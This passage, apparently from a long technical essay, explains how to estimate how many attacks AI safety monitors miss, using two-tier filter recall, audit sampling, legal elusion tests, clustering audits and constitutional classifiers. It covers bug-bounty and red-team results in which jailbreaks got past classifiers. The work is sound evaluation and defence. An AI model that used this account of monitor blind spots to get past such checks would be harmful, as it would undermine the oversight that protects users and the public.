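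A small random sample might not change that figure. If the service reviewed 1,000 unescalated exchanges and found no attacks, the formula would still give a recall of 100%, and the usual margin of error would be zero. For such cases, Tang and colleagues calculate the largest number of misses that would still leave at least a 2.5% chance of finding none in the sample. Here the limit is about 3,500 missed attacks a day, so the recall could be anywhere from 4% to 100%.

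### Test cases chosen by a classifier

Filtered data also distort measures that do not depend on a single threshold. A ROC curve plots sensitivity against specificity at every possible threshold, and the AUC, used earlier to compare credit models, is the area under that curve. Cook (2017), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, simulated a classifier with an AUC of 0.830 on randomly chosen cases. When Cook drew 1,000 cases and tested the classifier on only the 500 it scored highest, the AUC fell to 0.719. The selection had removed many low-scoring negatives that were easy to tell apart from positives, so the remaining cases were harder to rank.

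Filtered test data can make a monitor look worse at ranking exchanges but better at catching attacks. Cook proves that recall at a fixed threshold rises if the threshold is above the score needed to enter the test set, because the selection removes low-scoring positives, all of which the classifier would have missed.

The AUC can also be too high if a different classifier selects the cases. When Cook selected the cases with an equally strong classifier whose scores were unrelated to the tested classifier's, the tested classifier's AUC rose to 0.936. In this simulation, the two scores together almost determined the true outcome. Among cases with high scores from the selecting classifier, the negatives therefore usually had low scores from the tested classifier, which made them easy to recognise. When the selection also used the tested classifier's score, the AUC dropped to 0.683.

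A new monitor tested on traffic that an old filter escalated could therefore look better or worse than it is, depending partly on how similar it is to the filter. The size of the effect in practice would differ from Cook's result, because half of Cook's cases were positive, while harmful exchanges are rare in real traffic.

Cook also proposes a correction that estimates the full ROC curve from the selected cases. When the classifier had selected its own test cases, the correction recovered the true AUC of 0.830 on average. It gave 0.854 and 0.779 in the two simulations where a different classifier selected the cases. Like Heckman's method, it assumes that scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. An unfamiliar attack that scores close to zero would not fit that distribution.

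### Published recall figures for OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI published separate test results for the two tiers that guard ChatGPT agent against biological misuse. On traffic that resembled production, the topic filter detected biology content with 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision. On a test set of difficult cases, the reasoning monitor detected dangerous help with biology at 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision.

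It is tempting to multiply the two recalls and conclude that the system catches 80% of harmful exchanges. The correct formula for two tiers is

system recall = P(first tier escalates | harmful) × P(second tier flags | harmful and escalated).

Neither published figure belongs here. The 96.0% is the share of all biology texts, nearly all of them harmless, that the filter escalates. The labels behind that figure were also synthetic, so any biology text that the labelling process failed to recognise would not count as a miss. The 83.8% is the monitor's recall on hard cases, not on the harmful exchanges that reach it.

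The true recall could be higher or lower than 80%. If most harmful requests were in plain language, the filter might escalate 99% of them and the monitor might flag 95% of those, for a system recall of 94%. If many were disguised, the filter might escalate 70% and the monitor might flag 85% of those, for a system recall of 60%. The published figures are consistent with both cases. The system also checks each conversation at several points, which could raise its recall.

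The hard test set included successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, as well as borderline cases, all labelled by biology experts. Including old misses tends to lower the measured recall. Suppose an old monitor catches 900 of 1,000 harmful exchanges, and a new one catches 880 of those 900 and 60 of the other 100:

| Test cases | Old monitor's recall | New monitor's recall |
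|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 harmful exchanges | 90% | 94% |
| The 900 that the old monitor caught | 100% | 97.8% |
| The 100 that the old monitor missed | 0% | 60% |

Testing only on harmful examples the old monitor caught overstates recall for both the old and new monitors and ranks them in the wrong order. If the test set contains only examples the old monitor missed, measured recall is too low for both, and the new monitor's improvement is exaggerated.

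OpenAI's test set combines old misses with borderline cases, so the 83.8% score probably understates how well the monitor detects ordinary, clearly harmful requests. But the set includes only the old misses that somebody discovered, so a kind of attack that nobody has noticed is absent from the test and cannot lower the score.

For the GPT-5.6 family of models, OpenAI ran the two tiers together and measured their combined recall, which avoids multiplying figures from different tests (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, July 2026). The last column below shows what the overall recall would be if misses on prompts and on the model's replies were independent.

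| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on replies | Overall recall | Overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the overall figures. The estimates here assume that a conversation counts as caught when the system flags either the prompt or the reply, and that all the figures come from the same conversations. Under those assumptions, about 96% of the cybersecurity conversations with a missed reply also had a missed prompt, so checking both added less than one percentage point to the recall from checking the reply alone. In biology, about half did. A second check on the same conversation may therefore add much less protection than its own recall suggests.

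The test set had three sources, which probably bias the result in different directions. Some cases were borderline or plausibly high-risk examples from production traffic. The borderline ones make the test harder, but somebody or something had to notice each production case before it entered the test. Others came from OpenAI's technical investigations team and may include attacks that the filters missed. The rest were synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI wanted to cover but had not observed in production. That behaviour might not have occurred there, or the monitors might have failed to detect it.

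The overall recall depends on how many cases came from each source, but OpenAI discloses neither those numbers nor the system's precision. OpenAI separately reports an early recall of 93.5% on prompts from red-teamers who attempted tasks related to new kinds of biological threat, but this figure covers only a selection of key prompts.

### A test set that includes flagged prompts

OpenAI is more explicit about selection in its card for GPT-5.4. The cybersecurity test measures whether the model itself responds safely, not what a monitor catches. OpenAI took the prompts from production traffic and synthetic data, and selected them with several methods, including classifier flags and clustering, which groups texts by meaning. It warns that these are challenging cases and do not represent production behaviour.

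GPT-5.4 responded safely to 97.8% of the production prompts. Flagged prompts are more dangerous than average, which should lower the score. But the sample probably underrepresents dangerous prompts that the classifiers fail to recognise, and the model might handle those worse. Clustering can partly correct this because it does not require a prompt to look harmful. OpenAI does not specify how many prompts it chose that way, so it is unclear how much clustering helped.

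The same card describes a trial with more representative data. OpenAI took conversations broadly typical of recent traffic, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that 99.95% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy. ChatGPT agent had responded safely in 80.3% of the threatening harassment conversations in an earlier, deliberately difficult set. The models and categories differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the choice of conversations.

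OpenAI's trial estimates how often the model gives a bad reply. To estimate a monitor's recall, a team needs representative traffic and must also identify the harmful exchanges in it without relying on that monitor. If an automatic grader does this and misses the same kinds of harm as the monitor, it will label the exchanges the monitor missed as harmless, and the recall will look too high.

### Pooling in search-engine tests

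Researchers who compare search engines have a similar problem, because nobody can read a million documents for every query. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of workshops that began in 1992, uses a method called pooling. Each system ranks documents for a set of topics. Human assessors read the top-ranked documents from each system, often the first 100, and judge whether they are relevant. Every document outside this pool counts as irrelevant.

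Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, found that comparisons between systems in the early TREC results appeared reliable, but measured recall was too high because assessors had probably never seen many of the relevant documents. According to NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, one likely reason the comparisons held up is that the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems, so leaving them out affected most systems to a similar degree.

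Zobel also tested whether pooling was unfair to systems that had not contributed to the pool. For each system, he removed the relevant documents that only that system had found and recalculated its score as if it had not contributed. The average change was 0.5% in one collection and 2.2% in another. Scores can change by that much when different people judge the documents.

But pooling worked less well as collections grew. In *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) studied a collection of about a million news articles. For each of 50 topics, assessors had read the top 55 articles from each of 50 sets of results. Most systems ranked articles highly if they contained the words in the topic's title. A large collection had enough of these articles to fill the pool and crowd out relevant articles with different wording.

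One system had learned its search terms from relevant documents in an older collection instead of relying on the title words. It added 2,750 documents to the pool, of which about 405 were relevant documents that no other system had contributed. Its score was 0.266 with those documents and 0.202 without them. If its results had arrived after the assessors finished, its score would have been nearly a quarter lower because the assessors would never have read those relevant documents.

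Zobel's test can miss this bias when all the systems are alike. For a collection of 25 million web pages, the test changed scores by only 3.9% on average. Buckley and colleagues still suspected a strong bias, because nearly all the systems searched for title words and would have missed the same documents. Soboroff (2007) describes an attempt to supplement such a pool with judgments on a random sample of further documents. The sample ranked the systems somewhat differently from the pool.

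Pooling is also less suited to measuring recall than to measuring whether the top results are useful. *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics* reports that system rankings based on recall were less stable on most established test collections. This is a larger problem for safety monitoring, where teams need to know how many attacks they miss, not just which of two monitors is better.

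### A new filter tested on the old filter's labels

Suppose engineers at the invented service build a new filter that also escalates 50,000 exchanges a day. It catches 154 of the 156 attacks the old filter caught, and 26 of the 44 the old filter missed. The engineers compare the filters on one day's stored traffic and, as in pooling, count an exchange as harmless if the old filter did not escalate it.

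| Measure | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Measured recall | 100% | 98.7% |
| True recall | 78% | 90% |
| Measured precision | 0.312% | 0.308% |
| True precision | 0.312% | 0.360% |

The new filter catches 24 more attacks a day but looks slightly worse on both measures. The 26 attacks that only the new filter caught count as false alarms, and the old filter always scores 100% on recall because the list of known attacks contains only the ones it caught. A team that relied on these figures would keep the old filter.

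TREC solves this by letting every system contribute to the pool before scoring any of them. The service could likewise review the exchanges that either filter escalates. If the old filter had also escalated half of the new filter's 50,000 exchanges, the service would have to label another 25,000, most likely with the stronger monitor. The list of known attacks would grow to 182. The old filter's measured recall would be 156 out of 182, or 86%, and the new filter's would be 180 out of 182, or 99%.

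The new filter now correctly ranks first, but both figures are still too high because both filters missed the same 18 attacks. This matches Zobel's finding that pooling could compare systems fairly while overstating their recall. If engineers had trained both filters on similar data, the filters could share many more misses. They would then agree on most exchanges, and the team might mistake their agreement for evidence that few attacks were getting through.

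## Auditing the traffic that no filter flagged

The old and new filters at the invented service both miss the same 18 attacks, so comparing the filters cannot reveal them. A team can look for such misses by reviewing an audit sample, drawn at random from unescalated traffic with known selection probabilities. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that the team needs such a sample if it wants a guarantee that does not rest on assumptions about the missing labels. Labeling every escalated exchange does not limit how many attacks there could be in the rest of the traffic. The drawback is that an audit sample takes a lot of reading.

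### How many exchanges to read

The service misses 44 attacks a day among 950,000 unescalated exchanges, about one in 21,600. If a share *p* of the exchanges is harmful, the chance that *n* random draws include no harmful one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

The chance of finding no missed attacks falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The service would therefore need about 65,000 draws (3 × 21,600) for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At two minutes each, reading them would take about 2,170 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

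The same equation also gives an upper limit on the share of harmful exchanges when a sample contains none. If more than 3/*n* of the exchanges were harmful, at least 95% of samples of size *n* would include a harmful one, so finding none makes a higher share implausible. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 10,000 draws include no attacks, the share is probably below 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to 285 missed attacks a day, so recall could be as low as 156 ÷ (156 + 285), or 35%.

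| Draws | Hours of reading | Chance of finding any of the 44 | Most attacks missed per day, if none found | Lowest recall, if none found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | 5% | 2,850 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 333 | 37% | 285 | 35% |
| 65,000 | 2,170 | 95% | 44 | 78% |
| 285,000 | 9,500 | over 99% | 10 | 94% |

(The limit of 3,500 for 1,000 draws in the previous section is higher because it used a stricter cutoff of 2.5%.)

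Only a nearly perfect filter is likely to produce the good results in the bottom rows. If there were 44 real misses, a sample of 65,000 would include about three. The team would then estimate 44 misses, but the 95% interval would run from about 9 to 128, which corresponds to recall between 55% and 95%. To measure recall to within five points, the team would have to read about half of the day's unescalated traffic.

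An auditor cannot avoid most of this work by searching more cleverly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider audits meant to rule out *m* or more misses among *N*₀ unescalated items. They prove that, even when there are no misses, a valid audit can succeed reliably only if the auditor reads a number of items proportional to *N*₀/*m*. This holds even if the auditor chooses each item based on the previous ones and labels all the escalated items too. Simple random sampling already achieves this rate, so a better method could reduce only the constant multiplier.

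The team can spread the draws over a longer period, because the precision of the estimated share depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on the amount of traffic. About 2,200 draws a day would add up to 65,000 in a month. But the result would be an average for the month, and only a quarter of the draws could include an attack that began in the last week.

Tonneau and colleagues labelled 240,000 random tweets, of which about 1,700 were hateful. A sample of that size from the service's unescalated traffic would include about 11 attacks.

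### Reading more where attacks are likelier

A team can improve on simple random sampling by using stratified sampling, which means dividing the traffic into groups and reading a larger share of the suspicious groups. The reweighting described earlier keeps the estimate unbiased as long as every exchange has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

Suppose reviewers read 10% of the 45,000 exchanges that score nearest the threshold, or 4,500, and find three attacks. They also read 1% of the other 905,000, or 9,050, and find none. Each of the three attacks counts as ten because reviewers read one in ten exchanges in that group, so the team estimates 30 missed attacks and a recall of 156 out of 186, or 84%.

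Reviewers found no attacks in the 9,050 low-scoring exchanges they sampled, but the rule of three still allows up to 300 in the full group of 905,000 (3 ÷ 9,050 × 905,000). With 300 attacks there and 30 near the threshold, recall would be 32%, not the estimated 84%. If reviewers had found a single attack in the low-scoring sample, it would have counted as 100 and lowered the estimate to 55%. The three attacks found near the threshold are consistent with anything from 6 to 88 there, but most of the uncertainty comes from exchanges that the filter confidently passed.

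A standard formula, Neyman allocation, gives the most efficient way to divide a fixed number of reviews. It assigns them in proportion to

size of group × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of harmful exchanges in the group. Suppose 30 of the 44 missed attacks are near the threshold and 14 are in the low-scoring group. The formula would then assign about three-quarters of the reviews to the low-scoring group, even though it contains less than a third of the attacks, because it is so much larger.

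With the same 13,550 reviews, the typical error in the estimated number of misses would be about 55 for a simple random sample, 41 for the 10% and 1% split, and 40 for the best possible split. Stratifying reduces the error by about a quarter, but an error of 40 is still nearly as large as the number of misses the team is trying to estimate.

In practice, nobody knows beforehand where the misses are. Tang and colleagues, whose work on health records appeared in the previous section, therefore start with a small random pilot sample and use its results to decide whether to concentrate the remaining reviews on some risk groups or continue at random. A pilot may well find no misses in a large group, and the formula would then assign that group no further reviews. To prevent this, they add half a miss to the count in each group. If the service treated its 13,550 reviews as a pilot and made this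 adjustment, it would assign 84% of the next round to the low-scoring group. Without the adjustment, that group would get no reviews, and the audit would find none of the filter's misses there.

The gains from targeting were small. In simulations where the risk score predicted well where misses would occur, targeting reduced the typical error by about 4% on average. On the breast cancer records, targeting reduced the error in estimated recall for only one of three follow-up periods. Even an ideal allocation based on the true answers would have reduced the variance by only 7% to 19%.

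In *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, a master's thesis at Vilnius University, Leipus (2026) simulates a similar choice for a marketplace that wants to know what share of its listings are counterfeit. Measuring this share, called the prevalence, requires the same weighting as the recall audit. In most comparisons, targeted samples gave smaller errors than a random 5% of listings, but not always smaller than a random 10%. One design that did beat the 10% sample reviewed 95% of the listings a model had flagged and 20% of the rest, so it used at least twice as many reviews, which probably explains part of its advantage.

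The thesis's results show very little bias from targeting, although its summary warns that the bias may be considerable. At a prevalence of 0.5%, nearly all the error came from chance variation. Leipus points out that targeting only redistributes a fixed number of reviews, so when the harm is extremely rare, even a heavily targeted sample may include few cases. Missed attacks at the invented service are about a hundred times rarer than the counterfeits in that test.

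### Elusion tests in legal discovery

Lawyers have used audit samples for years. In American lawsuits, each side must search its files for documents relevant to the case and hand them over. The search may cover millions of emails, so lawyers use search terms or a trained classifier to decide which ones to read. They can then run an elusion test by reading a random sample of the documents they did not select. The elusion rate is the share of that sample that is relevant.

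ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size* explains part of the appeal of an elusion test. When relevant documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection has to be very large to give useful estimates of recall and precision. An elusion test avoids some of that reading and leaves nearly all the reviewed documents available for training the classifier.

A customary sample size is 2,399, which gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls the profession's attachment to this number an "odd fixation". The margin is reasonable if a tenth of the discarded documents might be relevant, but it is far too wide for estimating how many rare attacks were missed. If the service read 2,399 unescalated exchanges and found no attacks, it could still be missing nearly 1,200 a day, and its recall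 could be as low as 12%.

A patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how a low elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, can mislead. Favro, the court's special master (an outside expert who rules on particular issues), settled the matter in July 2023 in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. Deal Genius had handed over 54 documents in the round at issue and set aside 590,706. It read 2,397 of those and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. That is far below 2%, Favro's example of a benchmark parties might agree on. But it implies about 490 relevant documents in the discarded set, roughly nine times as many as the company had handed over in that round.

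O2COOL then proposed one more search term, which found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the random sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test. However, a properly drawn sample of 2,397 had an 89% chance of missing all 28, so the result does not suggest a faulty draw. The sample was too small to reliably find so few documents. Favro ordered the company to review the results of a further search.

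A 2% benchmark would be meaningless for the invented service, because even a filter that caught nothing would pass with an elusion rate of 200 in a million, or 0.02%.

Elusion tests also overlook relevant documents that reached a reviewer who then marked them as irrelevant. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (2026) illustrates this with an invented collection of five million documents:

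| Group | Documents | Relevant share in a random check | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and marked relevant | 250,000 | 90% | 225,000 |
| Reviewed and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 40% | 300,000 |
| Never reviewed | 4,000,000 | 2% | 80,000 |

An elusion test checks only the last group and accepts the reviewers' labels for the others. In the example, this gives a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%, while checking all three groups gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. The example assumes a very high error rate among reviewers, and the article's author works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But the article cites a 2024 study in which elusion tests overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five comparisons. In the American litigation over Uber and insulin prices, judges rejected plans to rely on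 elusion tests alone and required samples from all three groups.

A 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found a similarly large gap. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a team of 24 that reviewed 45,004 documents with the help of a classifier. The elusion test found no relevant documents among the discards, so estimated recall was 100%. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, and by that measure the team had found only 64% of the relevant ones. Because the sample contained only 73 relevant documents, the 64% is uncertain by about 11 points either way, but the 100% estimate was clearly wrong.

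For a monitoring team, the equivalent of a document wrongly marked irrelevant is an attack that the first tier escalates and the second tier clears. The second tier labels 49,844 escalated exchanges harmless each day. The running example assumes that these labels are all correct, but a real audit should include a random sample of them. If just 0.1% were wrong, the service would have missed about 50 more attacks, which exceeds the 44 in its unescalated traffic.

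### Reviewers who see almost nothing but harmless text

Reviewers' mistakes matter more in an audit than in ordinary review because attacks are so rare. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark one in 1,000 harmless exchanges as harmful. In an audit of 10,000 exchanges, they would raise about ten false alarms, while the sample would contain fewer than 0.5 real attacks on average. If the team counted those ten false alarms as real attacks, it would estimate 950 missed attacks a day.

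Leipus uses a standard correction for this:

true share = (share marked harmful − *β*) ÷ (*α* − *β*),

where *α* is the share of harmful items that reviewers recognise and *β* is the share of harmless items they wrongly mark. In the simulations, this correction step contributed more to the uncertainty than the sampling or the model did, and more accurate reviewers made the estimates much more precise. With very rare harm, the correction is almost unusable on its own. If the service believed that *β* was 0.10% when it was really 0.11%, its estimate would be wrong by about 100 attacks a day, more than twice the true number of misses.

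Having a second person check the ten marked exchanges is much easier than finding attacks that the first reviewer overlooked, which means rereading the other 9,990. The team can allow for overlooked attacks if it knows how often reviewers recognise an attack. If they recognise at least 80%, the limit of 285 missed attacks rises to 285 ÷ 0.8, or 356, and the lowest possible recall falls from 35% to 30%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari assume perfect labels in their main results but extend one of those results in this way.

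The Redgrave study suggests that even careful experts overlook some cases. The expert had marked 73 of the 1,000 documents as relevant. When the researchers showed him an AI system's reasoning on documents he had marked as irrelevant, he changed his mind about 10 of them. If he was right to change his mind, he had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron adds that nobody checked whether the AI system had corrected the expert or merely persuaded him.

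About one in every 14 documents that expert read was relevant. An auditor at the service would read for an average of 720 hours, about four months of full-time work, before reaching an attack, and their attention would very likely suffer. The team could slip known attacks into the reading queue to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they recognise, but this would not measure how well they recognise unfamiliar kinds of attack.

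### Auditing with a stronger model

A capable language model makes a much larger audit practical. In the Redgrave study, an AI system found 88% of the relevant documents using 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the human team found 64% in 1,123 hours. The AI system also flagged more irrelevant documents than the team, but this matters less in an audit because people can check what it flags.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) estimate that Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising conversations and grouping them by subject, cost $48.81 to run on 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a model could process a day of the service's unescalated traffic for about $460. Judging each exchange for harm is a different task and might cost more, but probably far less than having people read the traffic. If the model wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless exchanges, people could check the 950 false alarms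 in about 32 hours.

A model that reads everything removes the sampling error, but it may miss the same kinds of attack as the first tier. Of the 44 missed attacks, 8 are of kind A, the familiar kind, and 36 are of kind B. Suppose the auditing model recognises all 8 of kind A but only 9 of kind B. The service would then count 17 misses and put its recall at 156 out of 173, or 90%, when the true figure is 78%. Reading more traffic with the same model would not correct this.

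The risk should be smaller if the auditing model differs from the filter in design and training data. Anthropic's comparison of its probe with separate monitors suggests that a separate monitor may be a useful auditor for a probe. People would still have to read a random sample of the exchanges the auditing model cleared to measure what it misses, and the rule of three applies to that sample too.

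### Comparing clusters of traffic with classifier flags

Anthropic has used Clio for this kind of audit. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar summaries into clusters. A model then writes a title and description for each cluster, so an analyst can look through thousands of topics without reading the conversations.

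To test Anthropic's safety classifiers, Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of conversations from Claude.ai, whether or not a classifier had flagged them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. The researchers compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed (the correlation was 0.71), and the clusters where they differed were candidates for closer study.

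Some clusters of conversations had high ratings but few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Comparing the ratings with the flags also revealed false alarms on job applications, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

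This is good evidence that a random sample can reveal kinds of harm that classifiers miss, and it gives engineers a description of the problem as well as a number. But the researchers treated Claude's ratings as the truth, so the comparison could not reveal harm that both Claude and the classifiers missed. A correlation between cluster averages can also be high even when the two methods rate many individual conversations differently.

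Rare attacks are also hard to find by clustering. If the service sorted a day's million exchanges into 5,000 clusters, the average cluster would contain 200. Even if all 40 attacks of kind B ended up in one such cluster, they would make up only a fifth of it. If they were scattered among ordinary questions, they would hardly change any cluster's average. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

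Clio is better than audit sampling at finding harm that is spread across many conversations. It revealed a network of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. A reviewer who read any one of those conversations in an audit sample would have correctly marked it as harmless, because none of them broke Anthropic's rules individually. Together they were part of a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

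Sampling whole accounts can help when one user spreads an attack over several exchanges. Suppose an attack consists of five exchanges that look suspicious only together. If a team samples 1% of exchanges, the chance that it draws two or more of the five is about 0.1%. If it samples 1% of accounts and reads everything in them, it has a 1% chance of seeing all five. Each sampled account takes more reading than a single exchange, though, and this method still would not reveal a network in which each account does very little.

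Clio also makes an audit intrude less on users' privacy, which matters because a company's rules may not allow staff to read unflagged conversations. Analysts normally see only descriptions of clusters that include enough different accounts. For safety work, however, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check so it can trace abuse to particular accounts. A small number of authorised staff can see those results and may then read flagged conversations.

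### Releasing a random share of blocked payments

Auditing a payment fraud filter can require letting suspected fraud happen. When a company blocks a payment, it never finds out whether the customer would later have reported it as fraudulent. It can find out for a sample of payments by letting through a known, randomly chosen share of those it would otherwise block.

Suppose a company blocks 10,000 payments a week and releases 1% of them at random. If 30 of the 100 released payments are legitimate, each represents 100, so the company is wrongly blocking about 3,000 payments a week. The other 70 are fraudulent and, at an average loss of $80 each, cost the company $5,600. It could reduce this cost by releasing only 0.1% of the most suspicious payments and giving each released payment a weight of 1,000, but its estimate for that group would then depend on very few cases.

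This is the same method as Monedo's random loans, and it also causes real losses. By contrast, the only drawbacks of auditing unescalated traffic are the time spent reading it and the loss of privacy.

### Separate samples for measurement and training

An audit that measures recall well is a poor source of training data. In the stratified example, reviewers read 13,550 exchanges to find three attacks. A team that wants examples of attacks would do better to look where it expects to find them, such as among exchanges on which two filters disagree or in a cluster with high concern ratings. In the O2COOL case, one well-chosen search term found 28 relevant documents, while the random sample of 2,397 found two. But only the random sample could be used to estimate, roughly, how many others remained.

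A team also cannot measure a new filter's recall on the same audit sample it used to train that filter. If the service trained on the three attacks it found near the threshold, the new filter would probably catch those three. Its estimated recall on that sample would then be 100%, even if it still missed nearly all the others.

Lawyers make a related mistake, according to *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021). They often review documents until they seem to have found most of the relevant ones, then draw a random sample from the rest. If the sample contains no relevant documents, they stop. Otherwise they add the sample to the training data, continue the review and test again with a new sample. Repeating the test makes it more likely that an inadequate review will pass by chance.

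The same would happen at the service, where a random sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including none of the day's 44 missed attacks. If the team repeated the test after each retraining and the filter never improved, the filter would still have a 95% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a team to choose a filter, or a fixed list of candidates, before it looks at the audit labels. Even the fact that a filter failed counts as information from the audit if engineers use it to design the next one. After recording the result, the team can train on the labels, but it then needs a fresh sample to test the next filter, or a plan for repeated testing that it fixed in advance. Each fresh sample of 10,000 draws takes another 333 hours to read, at two minutes per draw.

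## Training data that does not depend on the filter

An audit can measure how much a filter misses, but it finds too few attacks to train the next filter. A team can get many more examples by having a language model write attacks, paying people to attack the system, or collecting reports from outsiders who notice misuse. These sources bypass the first tier, but they are selective too, because an attack enters the data only if somebody imagines it, has a reason to look for it, or notices its effects.

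### Attacks written from rules

Anthropic trained its weapons classifiers on synthetic text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method. It starts with a "constitution", a list of written rules that divide content into harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic then produced the examples in four steps:

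1. A language model without training to refuse harmful requests wrote requests that covered all the categories.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any accidental refusals.
3. Anthropic varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A language model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and wrote further attacks.

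The researchers added harmless requests from outside contractors rather than users. No step required a filter to flag a user's exchange, so these classifiers show that monitors need not learn only from flagged traffic. Cunningham and colleagues used the same method for the 2026 versions.

Synthetic data also solves the problem of volume. In their study of low-cost monitors, Cunningham and colleagues used an early version of the training set, which had about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The invented service confirms 156 attacks a day, so it would need more than seven months to collect 35,000 attacks. Once its engineers knew about kind B, they could write a rule for it and generate as many examples as they wanted.

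Developers can write rules only for the kinds of harmful request they already know about. If nobody writes a rule about gambling, the training set contains no harmful requests about gambling, however many users send them. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on jailbreak attempts that used methods left out of the training data. The system refused more than 95% of these attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. This is good evidence that the classifiers can recognise new jailbreak methods, but every attempt concerned one of ten chemical-weapons questions chosen in advance, so the test doesn't show whether they can recognise harmful requests about new subjects.

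A model that writes attacks may also keep writing the same one. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) warns that an automated search can become so good at one attack that it never finds a different one. The paper therefore measures the variety of attacks as well as their success.

The harmless examples can be unrealistic too. An early prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, mainly because Anthropic had prioritized catching attacks. A later version, with many more harmless categories and new thresholds, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The 2026 paper suggests training on data closer to production traffic, which might reduce false alarms further. A random sample of users' exchanges could supply realistic harmless examples without depending on the filter, but taking the harmful examples from flagged exchanges would bring back the selection bias.

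### What a bounty rewards

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's first bounty for these classifiers drew 800 applications. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, chosen for their available time, experience and ethical judgement, and estimate that 183 actively participated. The participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of Anthropic's questions about weapons, with a top reward of $15,000. They spent more than 3,000 hours in total, and nobody found one.

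In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a newer version. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, so a five-day test would have reported no successes. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Open recruitment may have helped the attackers succeed, but the prototype had also refused far more requests of every kind, and the public test's automatic grader gave attackers quick feedback.

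The 2026 paper compares four systems. In its bounty, an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
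| Two tiers, with a small model first | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production system, with a probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The production system did best, with one vulnerability found in about 1,736 hours of attacks, but a single vulnerability is weak evidence for a ranking. If it were as vulnerable as the two-tier system above it, 198,000 independent attempts would have a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, the chance would be 12%. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced half the questions before testing the last two systems.

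None of the bounty's 569,000 attempts on the earlier two-tier system produced a jailbreak that got the system to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had trained its next monitor only on the bounty's findings, the training data would have contained no examples of those attacks. The paper's results for the production system come from the bounty, so they do not rule out similar jailbreaks there.

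The payment rules also affect what people look for. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, was disappointed that the first bounty aimed at universal jailbreaks, since an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. Anthropic later raised the rewards for universal attacks and lowered them for narrower ones. That makes sense if the main danger is someone who needs help with every stage of making a weapon. It is less suitable for collecting training data, because an attack that works on one question can still be an example of an unknown kind of attack.

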